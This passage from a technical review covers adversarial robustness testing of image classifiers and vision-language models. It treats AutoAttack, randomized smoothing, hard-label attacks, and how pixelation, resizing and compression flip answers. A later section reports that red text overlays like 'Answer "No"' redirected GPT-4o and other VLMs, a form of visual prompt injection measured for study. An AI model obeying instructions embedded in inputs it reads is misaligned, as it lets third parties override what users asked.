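Gradients can also vanish by accident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its choices, but softmax then pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 network whose scores were large enough to cause this problem. A gradient search with the usual loss left it with 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.3% on unaltered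 images. Other searches lowered its accuracy to 40.2%.

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, which runs four searches with fixed settings, so testers don't need to tune anything. Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

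One Auto-PGD search uses the usual loss. The other targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn, using a loss based on the difference between the correct label's score and the target label's score, divided by the spread among the top few scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change this ratio, so large scores can't make the gradient vanish.

The third search, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a flip, so it estimates the minimal flipping distance directly. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries up to 5,000 random changes per image, keeping those that bring the model closer to a flip. AutoAttack counts an image as flipped if any of the four searches succeeds.

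This variety matters because a single search can fail badly. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss and 0% under Auto-PGD with the ratio, while its developers had reported 31.4%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The resistant CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 45.8% from their own twenty-step search.

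AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one network with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, AutoAttack gave 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%.

Liu and colleagues identified a more common weakness in gradient searches, most of which try to raise the loss by lowering the correct label's probability. The choice flips only when another label becomes more probable than the correct one. They describe two altered versions of the same image. In one, the correct label had a probability of 30.3% and the next most probable label had 20.2%, so the choice stayed the same. In the other, the correct label had 34.7% and another label had 57.5%, so the choice flipped even though the loss was lower.

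The Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) method first lowers the probability of the correct label. It then lowers the probabilities of the other leading labels one after another, so that probability concentrates on a single wrong label. In one comparison, ordinary projected gradient descent missed 190 flips that another search had found, and SDM missed 20 of those. Liu and colleagues estimate that such misses affect 1.5% to 3% of images.

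On eight networks trained to resist perturbations, SDM alone found almost as many flips as AutoAttack with 15% to 20% of the computation. When SDM replaced Auto-PGD inside AutoAttack, average robust accuracy fell by only 0.41 percentage points. AutoAttack therefore seems to be nearly as good as the best current searches on networks of this kind, and large errors are more likely with unusual designs. Auto-PGD was slightly ahead of SDM on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16 levels and above, according to Liu and colleagues' figures, although they write that SDM did best at every budget.

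### What RobustBench standardises

Developers used to choose their own budgets and searches, which made their results hard to compare. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, standardises both. The L∞ budget is 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 levels on ImageNet. The L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The organisers run AutoAttack on each network and list its robust accuracy next to its accuracy on unaltered images. They also list any lower robust accuracy that someone finds with a different search.

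RobustBench only accepts networks that standard searches can test fairly. A network's gradients must generally be non-zero, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. These rules exclude most of the designs that Athalye and colleagues defeated, though they could also exclude a good defence. AutoAttack also warns when Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, brings accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient searches. Such a gap suggests that the gradients are unreliable, as they were for the network that fell to 7.4%.

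A leaderboard entry gives accuracy at one budget, and Durgule's two networks show how little that can reveal about accuracy at other budgets. RobustBench also separately ranks networks on common image corruptions, but it averages accuracy over many corrupted images rather than searching for the worst case. Croce and colleagues caution that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use, because both kinds of test may miss some realistic changes. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds that the leaderboard lacks ordinary networks for comparison, so readers cannot see how much accuracy a robust network loses on unaltered images.

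### Certificates from randomized smoothing

A certificate proves that no perturbation below a certain size changes a model's choice, so it gives a lower bound on the minimal flipping distance. Methods that analyse a network exactly have been limited to fairly small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the best guarantee that smoothing with Gaussian noise can give.

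The method turns any classifier, called the base model, into a new one, called the smoothed model. The smoothed model adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks the base model for a label, and repeats this with fresh noise many times. Its choice is the label that the base model returns most often. Suppose the base model gives the top label to a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies and the runner-up to a share $p_B$. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below $R$ can change the smoothed model's choice, where

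$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and

$$R = 0.125 \times 2.56 \approx 0.32.$$

The proof uses the worst base model that fits the observed shares. With two labels, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Under a perturbation of length $d$, the top label's share can fall no lower than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$. In the example, the share starts at 90%, and this lower limit is 74% at a distance of 0.16 and 50% at 0.32, where the rival label could tie. Because the worst-case model also fits the observed shares, nobody can prove a larger radius from the shares alone.

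In practice, one must estimate the shares from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate and allowed at most a 0.1% chance of error. Each certificate took 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. A prediction without a certificate needed only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the model gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. At an L2 radius of 0.5, they certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures, using a smoothed model with 67% ordinary accuracy. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, using a model with 44% ordinary accuracy.

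The certificate applies only to the smoothed model. The base model may still flip under a much smaller perturbation, so a company that deploys it instead has no guarantee. The base model also has to recognise very noisy pictures, which usually requires training it on them. Cohen and colleagues did this and found that more noise allowed larger certified radii but lowered accuracy at small radii.

A radius of 0.32 is also tiny compared with most visible edits. It allows a single pixel value to change by 82 levels, but a change spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture can move each value by only 0.21 levels. Light pixelation that typically moves each value by 5 levels has an L2 length of 7.6, 24 times the radius. The slight shifts of the Einstein portrait have a mean squared error of about 871, which would correspond to a length of 45 in a colour picture of this size,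 or 140 times the radius. The smoothed model may well keep its choice under such edits, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

### Models that return only a choice

Many commercial services return only an answer, without scores or gradients. *GuidedRay* (2026) formalizes this setting for image classifiers: the tester sees only the top label and may submit a fixed number of queries. The tester cannot compute the decision margin, but can still find an upper bound on the minimal flipping distance.

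The tester needs a second picture that the model labels differently, such as a dog if the original shows a cat. The model's answer changes somewhere on the straight line between the two pictures. The tester submits the midpoint, keeps the half of the line that contains the change, and repeats. If the pictures are 45 apart in L2 distance, 13 queries locate the change to within 0.01.

This gives the distance to a flip in one direction, which is usually much longer than the shortest distance. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes finding the smallest change as a search over all directions for the one with the shortest distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that measuring each direction by repeated halving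 uses many queries. The tester can instead compare a new direction with the current best using one query, by moving the image the current best distance in a slightly different direction. If the answer is still flipped, the new direction is at least as good.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses a related idea to estimate a gradient from the model's answers alone. At a point where the answer changes, it tries many small random perturbations and records which ones produce a flip. It reverses the perturbations that did not produce a flip, then averages the whole set. The average points approximately in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The method takes a step in that direction, uses binary search to return to a point where the answer changes, and repeats the process.

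With 100 random perturbations and 13 halvings per round, 50 rounds would take 5,650 queries for one image. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, the search would take about three minutes. Every query may also cost money, and a provider might block an account that submits thousands of nearly identical pictures. The bound also tends to be looser than one from a search with gradients. Croce and colleagues report that RayS, a leading choice-only search at the time, tended to overestimate robust accuracy compared with the developers' own tests.

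VLMs often sample their answers randomly, which also makes the smallest change harder to measure. A search for that change ends very close to the point where two answers are equally likely, so the model may give either answer to the same image. The tester then has to repeat queries and decide how often the answer must change to count as a flip.

Randomized smoothing also needs only the model's answers, and its proof allows the base model to be random. But at 1,800 requests per minute, the 100,000 queries for one certificate would take 56 minutes, and certificates for 1,000 images would take 39 days. An outside tester also cannot train the model to handle noise, so the certified radii might be small. Testing a particular mild edit takes only one query for the original image and one for the edited image, or several of each if the model samples its answers.

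## Pixelation, resizing and compression

Most changes to a picture before it reaches a model are made for reasons unrelated to the model. A phone compresses a photograph to save space, a website shrinks it to fit a page, and the software that prepares it for the model often resizes it again. Each of these steps can flip the model's choice, even though none is designed to.

### What each edit removes and adds

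Pixelation divides a picture into equal square blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average colour. A 2×2 block with grey values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes four pixels of 25. The picture keeps its size and coarse shapes but loses all variation inside the blocks, and straight edges appear where the blocks meet.

Those false edges make pixelated pictures harder for people to recognise. Goffaux (2016), in *Book Review*, describes how Harmon and Julesz pixelated a portrait of Abraham Lincoln in 1973. The portrait became harder to recognise as the blocks grew, but easier again when they blurred the pixelated version, although blurring adds no information about Lincoln. They thought the fine detail of the block edges masks the coarse detail of the face. Ten years later, Morrone and colleagues found that adding fine random noise also helps, which suggests that the block shapes interfere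 with seeing the shape of the face. A face needs at least 16 blocks across the picture to be recognisable. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that allows blocks up to 14 pixels wide, which is far coarser than light pixelation.

Other common edits leave different traces:

| Edit | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | All variation inside each block | Straight edges between blocks |
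| Downsampling (shrinking) | Detail too fine for the smaller grid | False coarse patterns, if it drops pixels without averaging first |
| Upsampling (enlarging) | Nothing, if the whole picture stays in view | New pixels estimated from their neighbours |
| Blur | Fine detail, without regard to blocks | Soft transitions in place of sharp edges |
| JPEG compression | Mostly faint, fine detail | Ripples near sharp edges and, at low quality, visible block edges |

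Pixelation has the same effect as shrinking a picture by averaging each block of pixels, then enlarging it by copying each resulting pixel. JPEG also works on blocks, usually of 8×8 pixels, but it describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns more coarsely than the broad ones, so a block usually keeps much of its internal structure.

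### How an untargeted edit moves the margin

For a linear classifier, one can work out exactly what pixelation does to the decision margin. Take one block with pixel values $x_i$ and margin weights $w_i$, and write $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{w}$ for their averages over the block. Pixelation replaces each $x_i$ with $\bar{x}$, so the margin changes by

$$\sum_i w_i(\bar{x} - x_i) = -\sum_i (w_i - \bar{w})(x_i - \bar{x}).$$

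The right-hand side is zero if all the weights in the block are equal. In the block with values 10, 20, 30 and 40, pixelation changes the pixels by +15, +5, −5 and −15, and with equal weights these changes cancel. With weights of −0.01, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the margin falls by 0.4, because the pixels with higher values have higher weights and pixelation removes the differences between the values.

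This is why an edit that wasn't designed to fool the model can affect its output more than random noise of the same size. If a classifier has learned to recognise cats partly by the texture of fur, its weights will tend to match that texture in many blocks of a cat picture. Pixelating each block then slightly reduces the margin of "cat", and the reductions add up. If the fine texture favours a rival class, pixelation instead widens the margin or corrects a mistake. For a deep network, the formula is only a local approximation, because the effective weights change with the picture and the new block edges can activate parts of the network that were inactive for the original.

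### Stripes and aliasing

Suppose a program halves the width and height of a picture made of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. If the program averages each 2×2 block, the small picture is a uniform grey, because every block contains two black and two white pixels. If it keeps only every second pixel, all the pixels it keeps come from stripes of the same colour, so the small picture is entirely black or entirely white. Shifting the original sideways by one pixel switches this second result from black to white or from white to black, while the averaged version stays grey.

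A shift that no viewer would notice has changed every pixel of the small picture as much as possible. The cause is aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new grid reappears as a false, coarser pattern. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples for each repeat of a regular pattern. These stripes repeat every two pixels, so keeping every second pixel gives only one sample per repeat.

Averaging first reduces aliasing but does not eliminate it. If the stripes are two pixels wide and line up with the 2×2 blocks, averaging produces crisp black and white stripes. After a one-pixel shift, each block covers half a black stripe and half a white one, and the result is uniform grey. With exactly two samples per repeat, the bare minimum, the outcome still depends on how the picture lines up with the grid.

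Convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers before transformers, have the same problem in their internal layers. They slide small filters over the picture but, to save computation, keep the results only at every second position or so, a spacing called the stride. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates the problem with the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling, a common shrinking step, takes the larger number from each pair and returns 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one position, it returns 1, 1, 1, 1. This happens because half the results are discarded; if the network kept the maximum at every position, the output would move along with the input. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) adds that average pooling causes less aliasing than max-pooling or strided filters.

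Strides multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, put the combined stride of one large classifier, InceptionResNetV2, at 60. They therefore expect only one in 60², or 3,600, of the possible shifts to preserve its response exactly. After any other shift, the deep layers compute somewhat different numbers. The model often still makes the same choice because the margin is wide enough, so the calculation explains how a shift can cause a flip but not how often this happens.

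### Patches and the resizing step

Vision transformers, which most VLMs use as their vision encoders, cut the image into fixed square patches and turn each patch into an embedding. With 16×16-pixel patches, a 224×224 image is cut into 196 patches, which acts like a stride of 16. A horizontal shift of one pixel moves one column of every patch, a sixteenth of its content, into the next patch. Patch contents stay intact only when the shift is a multiple of 16 in both directions, which is true of one shift in 256. Even then, each patch has a new position, which the transformer also uses.

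Resizing can matter more than pixelation or compression. A phone photograph might be 4,032 pixels wide, and a model with a 224-pixel input needs it shrunk to one-eighteenth of that width. If the software averages each 18×18 region, pixelating the original in 2×2 blocks makes almost no difference, because the averages barely change. If the software picks a single pixel from each region, it discards 323 of every 324 pixels, and both pixelation and a slight shift of the image can alter the ones it keeps. Applying the same 2×2 pixelation after shrinking removes detail that the model would otherwise receive. Block size is therefore a poor measure of an edit's strength unless the original picture's size and the resizing method are also known.

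Some VLMs don't use a fixed input size. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which divides a large picture into a variable number of pieces, with SmolVLM2-500M, which uses a fixed-resolution encoder. The fixed-resolution model was expected to suffer more from blur. Erol blurred 100 pictures on which both models had answered correctly, and each model lost three of its correct answers. Three errors each are too few to tell whether input handling matters, particularly as the models also differ greatly in size and numerical precision.

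An edit can also leave a trace in the embedding without changing the image's content. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues trained a linear classifier on embeddings from 47 image encoders to identify how each picture had been processed. For some CLIP-type encoders, it identified which of six JPEG settings a picture had with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. It did similarly well at distinguishing three amounts of resizing. The interpolation method used in resizing was harder to identify, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above the 25% chance level.

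Ramos and colleagues then tested whether these traces affect the predicted label, giving each test picture the label of its nearest neighbours among labelled pictures. When the labelled pictures all had one JPEG setting and the test picture had another, accuracy was only slightly lower than with identical settings. Accuracy changed much more when they tied the setting to the label, for example by giving the test picture's setting to every wrong category and a different one to the right category. Compression alone therefore rarely outweighed the content, but it could change the choice when only some candidates shared the test picture's compression. CLIP-type encoders were the most sensitive, possibly because their training involves few deliberate distortions. When the researchers trained one such model with and without distortions, the traces were weaker in the version trained with them.

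### Graded tests and VLM-RobustBench

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for such edits. It applies noise, blur, weather effects, pixelation and other corruptions to ImageNet pictures at several levels of severity. Its summary score, the mean corruption error, divides a model's error rate under each corruption by that of a reference model and averages the results. The score allows comparisons between models, but it reflects both sensitivity to corruption and accuracy on clean pictures. A model that makes few mistakes on clean pictures can score well even if corruption raises its error rate more than it raises the reference model's.

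*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extended the approach to VLMs. It used 49 types of edit, 42 of them at low, medium and high severity and the other seven, such as mirroring, either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. It tested 11 models with downloadable weights on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level reasoning. Removing the picture lowered the nine main models' scores by an average of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is the better test of vision.

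These are the average losses of accuracy on MMBench, in percentage points, for three Qwen3-VL and three InternVL3.5 models:

| Edit | Qwen, low | Qwen, medium | Qwen, high | InternVL, low | InternVL, medium | InternVL, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.16 | 0.35 | 6.06 | 0.55 | 1.60 | 12.97 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 | 9.81 | 8.28 | 7.11 |
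| Elastic distortion | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 | 0.78 | 7.94 | 26.30 |
| Upsampling | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 | 3.83 | 17.55 | 30.56 |

Light pixelation had a mild effect. The low, medium and high settings are scale factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which presumably means the picture was shrunk by that factor and enlarged again. If so, low severity would merge only an occasional pair of neighbouring pixels, while medium would produce 2×2 blocks and high 5×5 blocks. A loss of 0.35 points is about nine of the three Qwen models' 2,607 answers. For the other three main models, pixelation was not among the five most damaging edits at low or medium severity, so they lost at most 2.3 and 6.0 points respectively. At high severity, where pixelation is too coarse to count as a slight change, Gemma 3 lost 11.4 points and the two Molmo 2 models lost 8.3 on average.

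How bad an edit looks was a poor guide to how much it hurt accuracy. Averaged over nine models, low-severity glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while darkening the picture to a tenth of its brightness lowered it by 1.6. The brightness figure is uncertain because the breakdown by family gives the Qwen models a loss of 3.99 points, which is more than their newly wrong answers could account for. Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels, as frosted glass does, and then smooths them. It did less harm at higher severities. Saxena and colleagues list only the strength of the smoothing as a setting for it, so perhaps stronger smoothing hides the scrambled pixels, much as blurring helped people recognise the pixelated Lincoln.

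The largest losses came from upsampling, up to 33.9 points for one Molmo model, and from elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were on a rubber sheet. The upsampling result is hard to interpret because enlarging a picture smoothly removes nothing, and most resizing software would shrink it again. Saxena and colleagues attribute the loss to interpolation artefacts, but they specify only the enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6. If their program also cropped the enlarged picture to its original size, a factor of 6 would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene, and a loss of 30 points would not be surprising. Until someone checks this, the figure is weak evidence that ordinary resizing is dangerous.

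Saxena and colleagues conclude that VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and suggest that fixed patches are the reason. On this account, scrambling or warping the pixels produces patches unlike those from training, while changes in brightness leave the structure of each patch intact. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not test it, for instance by comparing encoders with and without patches, and some of their results fit it badly. Solarising, which inverts the brightest pixel values without moving any pixels, lowered the Qwen models' scores by 5.5 points at low severity. Pixelation with 2×2 blocks had almost no effect, even though it changes the fine structure of every patch.

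Most mild edits had little effect on accuracy. Of the 378 combinations of a model and a low-severity edit on MMBench, 304 lowered accuracy by one point or less. Saxena and colleagues report that the loss did not rise steadily with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. They rule out chance because each edit gives the same result every time. But a single question changes the score by 0.12 points on MMBench and 0.19 on MMMU-Pro, so one answer can reverse the order of two harmless edits, and a different sample of questions might well restore it. The glass blur pattern is much too large and consistent to be explained this way.

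The later conference version of *VLM-RobustBench* covers 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings.

### More flips than lost points

Saxena and colleagues counted both the flips that caused mistakes and those that corrected them. As in the shift test by Wani and colleagues, the two partly cancelled out in the accuracy figures. Across all low-severity edits on MMBench, 1.79% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.74 points although at least 2.84% of answers flipped. On MMMU-Pro, the shares were 2.16% and 1.74%, so accuracy fell by 0.42 points and at least 3.90% of answers flipped, about nine times the drop in accuracy. These totals leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which could be common on MMMU-Pro because each question has ten options and the models answer most questions wrongly.

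They give no such breakdown for pixelation, so its flip rate at low and medium severity could be several times higher than its tiny losses there. Direct measurements of changed answers exist mainly for other mild edits, such as shifts and changes in exposure.

None of these studies showed the same lightly pixelated pictures to both people and models. The nearest comparison is in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (Malik, Crowder and Mingolla, 2022). In one test, the researchers divided 320 by 320 pixel pictures into blocks and shuffled the pixels inside each block. This preserves each block's average colour, as pixelation does, but fills the block with noise instead of a flat colour. With 20-pixel blocks, 16 across the picture, the classifier ResNet50 recognised 79.1% of the pictures, compared with 86.2% of unaltered ones. The 32 human participants did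 much worse than the networks when every pixel inside the blocks moved.

The comparison was uneven, though, because Malik and colleagues trained a separate network on each kind of shuffling, while the participants practised on 11 sample pictures and saw three test pictures per setting. Block averages evidently contain enough information for a network trained to use them. This doesn't show how an ordinary model would react to the same pictures without that training, which is the question relevant to flips.

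### Compression before and after a search

Researchers have often treated compression as a defence against adversarial perturbations, because many perturbations consist of faint, fine detail, which JPEG removes. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) accept this reasoning when an image is perturbed and then compressed. But they argue that compressing the image before perturbing it makes the model's choice easier to flip.

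Evans and colleagues tested ResNet-18, a small classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The network classified 79.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The fast gradient sign method (the one-step search) reduced this to 23.4%, and compressing the perturbed pictures raised it to 45.9%. When they compressed the pictures first and then searched for perturbations of the compressed versions, accuracy fell to 8.5%.

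The defensive half of this result is plausible, but the amplifying half is much weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues write that the budgets were identical, yet their list of default settings gives the one-step search a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale without compression and 0.02 with it. The multi-step search got 2 grey levels and five steps without compression, and about 5 levels and ten steps with it. A separate comparison on the same network does match the budgets:

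| Budget (0–1 scale) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step search only | 42.1% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| JPEG first, then one-step search | 38.2% | 19.5% | 8.5% | 3.8% |

The gap is now between 0.7 and 3.9 points, and the 8.5% from the demonstration reappears at a budget where the search alone leaves 10.0%. Strong JPEG compression, without any search, lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger network, from 80.1% to 66.3% on ImageNet. The attacks used milder compression, but it may still have flipped some of the pictures in the remaining gap by itself. The gaps were larger, at 4.5 to 8.8 points, for six CIFAR-100 models trained to resist perturbations, all with a stated budget of 8 levels. Some amplification may therefore be real, though compression alone may also account for part of these larger gaps.

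Evans and colleagues attribute the effect to smaller margins. They took 100 correctly classified pictures, made small changes to each in two directions, one of them along the gradient, and then compressed every altered version. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, fewer versions kept the right label and their average margin shrank. This supports the idea that heavy compression leaves a picture closer to flipping, but it does not isolate the effect of compressing first, because here too the compression came after the change.

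The accompanying mathematics is also doubtful. Evans and colleagues conclude that the distance to a flip is at most $m / (L_f L_C)$, where $m$ is the margin of the compressed picture, $L_C$ is the fastest rate at which the compressed picture can change with the original, and $L_f$ is the fastest rate at which the scores can change with the compressed picture. But a limit on how fast the scores can change guarantees a minimum distance to a flip, so the argument gives a lower bound, up to a constant factor, rather than an upper one. JPEG's rounding is a further problem because a value on a rounding threshold can jump after an arbitrarily small change, in which case no finite $L_C$ exists.

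In deployed systems, the order depends on who handles the file last. If a seller uploads an altered product photo to a website that compresses it again, the compression comes after the alteration, which is the order that helps the model. To exploit the other order, someone would have to alter the picture after its last compression. Even the helpful order offers limited protection, because someone who knows that compression will follow can include it in the search for an effective alteration. They can do this by approximating the compression's gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did for other defences that process the picture before the model receives it.

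## How often models change their answers under mild edits

A drop in accuracy shows only part of the problem, so several research groups have compared a model's answer on each edited image with its answer on the original. Their main figures range from 7% to 93%, partly because they count different things and partly because some edits add words to the image.

### Three ways to count flips

The flip rate is the share of edited pictures on which the model's choice differs from its choice on the original. Image vulnerability is the share of originals for which at least one of the tested edits causes a flip. With $N$ images and $K$ edits of each, let $f_{ik}$ be 1 if edit $k$ flips image $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

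$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} f_{ik}, \qquad \text{image vulnerability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_k f_{ik}.$$

Suppose a tester applies 20 edits to each of 100 pictures and finds 100 flips, a flip rate of 5%. Image vulnerability, the share of pictures that flip under at least one edit, could be anywhere from 5%, if the same five pictures flip under every edit, to 100%, if every picture flips under exactly one. Adding edits to a test can raise image vulnerability but never lower it, so the figure means little without the number of edits.

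Both measures treat the answer on the original as the reference, although that answer may be the odd one out. If a model answers "yes" for the original and "no" for all 27 edited versions, every version counts as a flip, yet 27 of the 28 answers agree. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also use answer entropy, which treats the original as one more version:

$$H_i = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the share of versions of image $i$ that received answer $a$. Entropy is zero if all the answers agree. It is 0.22 bits if one of 28 versions gets a different answer, whichever version that is, and 1 bit if two answers split the versions evenly.

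An older measure, the flip probability, uses sequences of pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released ImageNet-P alongside ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Each ImageNet-P sequence starts from an ImageNet picture and has more than 30 frames. In most types of sequence, the picture changes a little from one frame to the next. In one type, for example, it slides sideways by one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of frames that the model labels differently from the frame before. Noise sequences have no natural order, so their frames are compared with the original picture instead.

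Comparing neighbouring frames can give a very different number from comparing each frame with the original. If a classifier labels the first 11 of 31 frames "cat" and the other 20 "dog", only one of the 30 steps changes the label, a flip probability of 3.3%. But 20 of the 30 later frames have a different label from the first, a flip rate of 67%. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, use "flip rate" for a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, so 50% in their tables means half as many flips as AlexNet.

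### Flips cluster

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested five downloadable VLMs on NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about photographs. Each question comes with two pictures that have different answers, so a model can't do well by ignoring the picture. The researchers applied 27 edits to each picture. The smallest sideways shift was four pixels, and the two-pixel shift of the butterfly photograph was a separate demonstration.

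These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and for GPT-4o on the first 560 pictures:

| Edits (number of versions) | Qwen flip rate | Qwen image vulnerability | GPT-4o flip rate | GPT-4o image vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift, 4 to 16 pixels (8) | 6% | 17% | 8% | 19% |
| Padding or cropping, 4 to 16 pixels (8) | 7% | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees either way (2) | 8% | 17% | 8% | 15% |
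| Shrinking to 90% (1) | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Shrinking, then padding (2) | 8% | 9% | 8% | 11% |
| Text written on the picture (6) | 9% | 25% | 34% | 92% |
| All 27 | 7% | 36% | 14% | 93% |

Qwen's choice flipped on 7% of edited pictures, but 36% of originals flipped under at least one of their 27 edits. If every edit had an independent 7% chance of causing a flip, 86% of originals would have flipped at least once (1 − 0.93²⁷), so the flips are concentrated in a minority of pictures. The average picture flipped under 1.9 of its edits, and those that flipped at all did so under about five on average.

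Different edits can flip the same picture because the picture, or the question about it, is fragile, or because the edits are nearly the same. The two versions of shrinking and padding differ only in whether the border is black or white. Each flipped about 8% of pictures and together they flipped 9%, so they flipped mostly the same pictures. Rotating left and rotating right also flipped about 8% each but 17% together, so hardly any picture flipped under both. A picture that doesn't flip under one kind of edit may therefore still flip under another.

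Fragility also depends on what the question asks. In another test on SEED-Bench, at least one sideways shift changed Qwen's answer for 31% of counting questions, 31% of questions about text in the picture, and 14% of questions about the overall scene. Miscounting by one is enough to change an answer, whereas many different details can identify a scene such as a kitchen. Qwen's image vulnerability stayed between 34% and 38% across SEED-Bench and two collections of documents and photographs containing text. On NaturalBench, image vulnerability varied more between models, from 23% for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 52% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

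Different models change their answers on some of the same pictures. The correlation between two models' patterns of stable and unstable pictures ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 and was highest for the two Qwen models. Some of the fragility therefore comes from the picture and question, but most is specific to the model.

### Text overlays

The 93% for GPT-4o comes almost entirely from text added to the pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues placed short red phrases near the centre, such as 'Answer "No"' or an order to reply "I dont know". GPT-4o changed its answer 34% of the time under these overlays and about 8% of the time under every other kind of edit. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, overlays changed the answer for 41% of pictures and sideways shifts for 17%.

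The direction of the errors suggests that the models treated the overlaid phrases as instructions. When the right answer was "yes", accuracy was 73% without an overlay, 52% with 'Answer "No"' and 81% with 'Answer "Yes"'. On questions whose right answer was a letter such as A, the same phrases made almost no difference. Cropping a photograph doesn't trigger this weakness, because it adds no text to the image.

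A text overlay also hides part of the picture and adds sharp edges. To separate these effects from the effect of the text, Wani and colleagues drew boxes of the same size with different contents, again testing Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench. The flip rate was 4.3% for an empty box, 6.4% for a box of random characters, and 19.2% for a box with an instruction such as "Answer is B". Most of the flips with the instruction box therefore came from the meaning of the text.

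The overlaid instructions always named an option the model had not chosen, but it usually kept its original answer. When that answer was right, the overlay changed it to a wrong one in 10.7% of cases.

Neither study gives an image vulnerability for all its non-text edits combined. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that figure must lie between 17%, the vulnerability to shifts alone, and 36%. Elsewhere in their paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe 71% of pictures as visually stable. If that count leaves out the overlays, the figure would be 29%, but they don't explain the difference.

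### Flips that cancel out

Wani and colleagues found an image vulnerability of 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B, averaged over four runs of 3,500 different pictures each. The edits largely matched those on NaturalBench, and the flip rate was 7.9%.

Across 83,783 edited pictures, the edits changed 2,821 answers from right to wrong and 2,690 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by 0.16 percentage points, while 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

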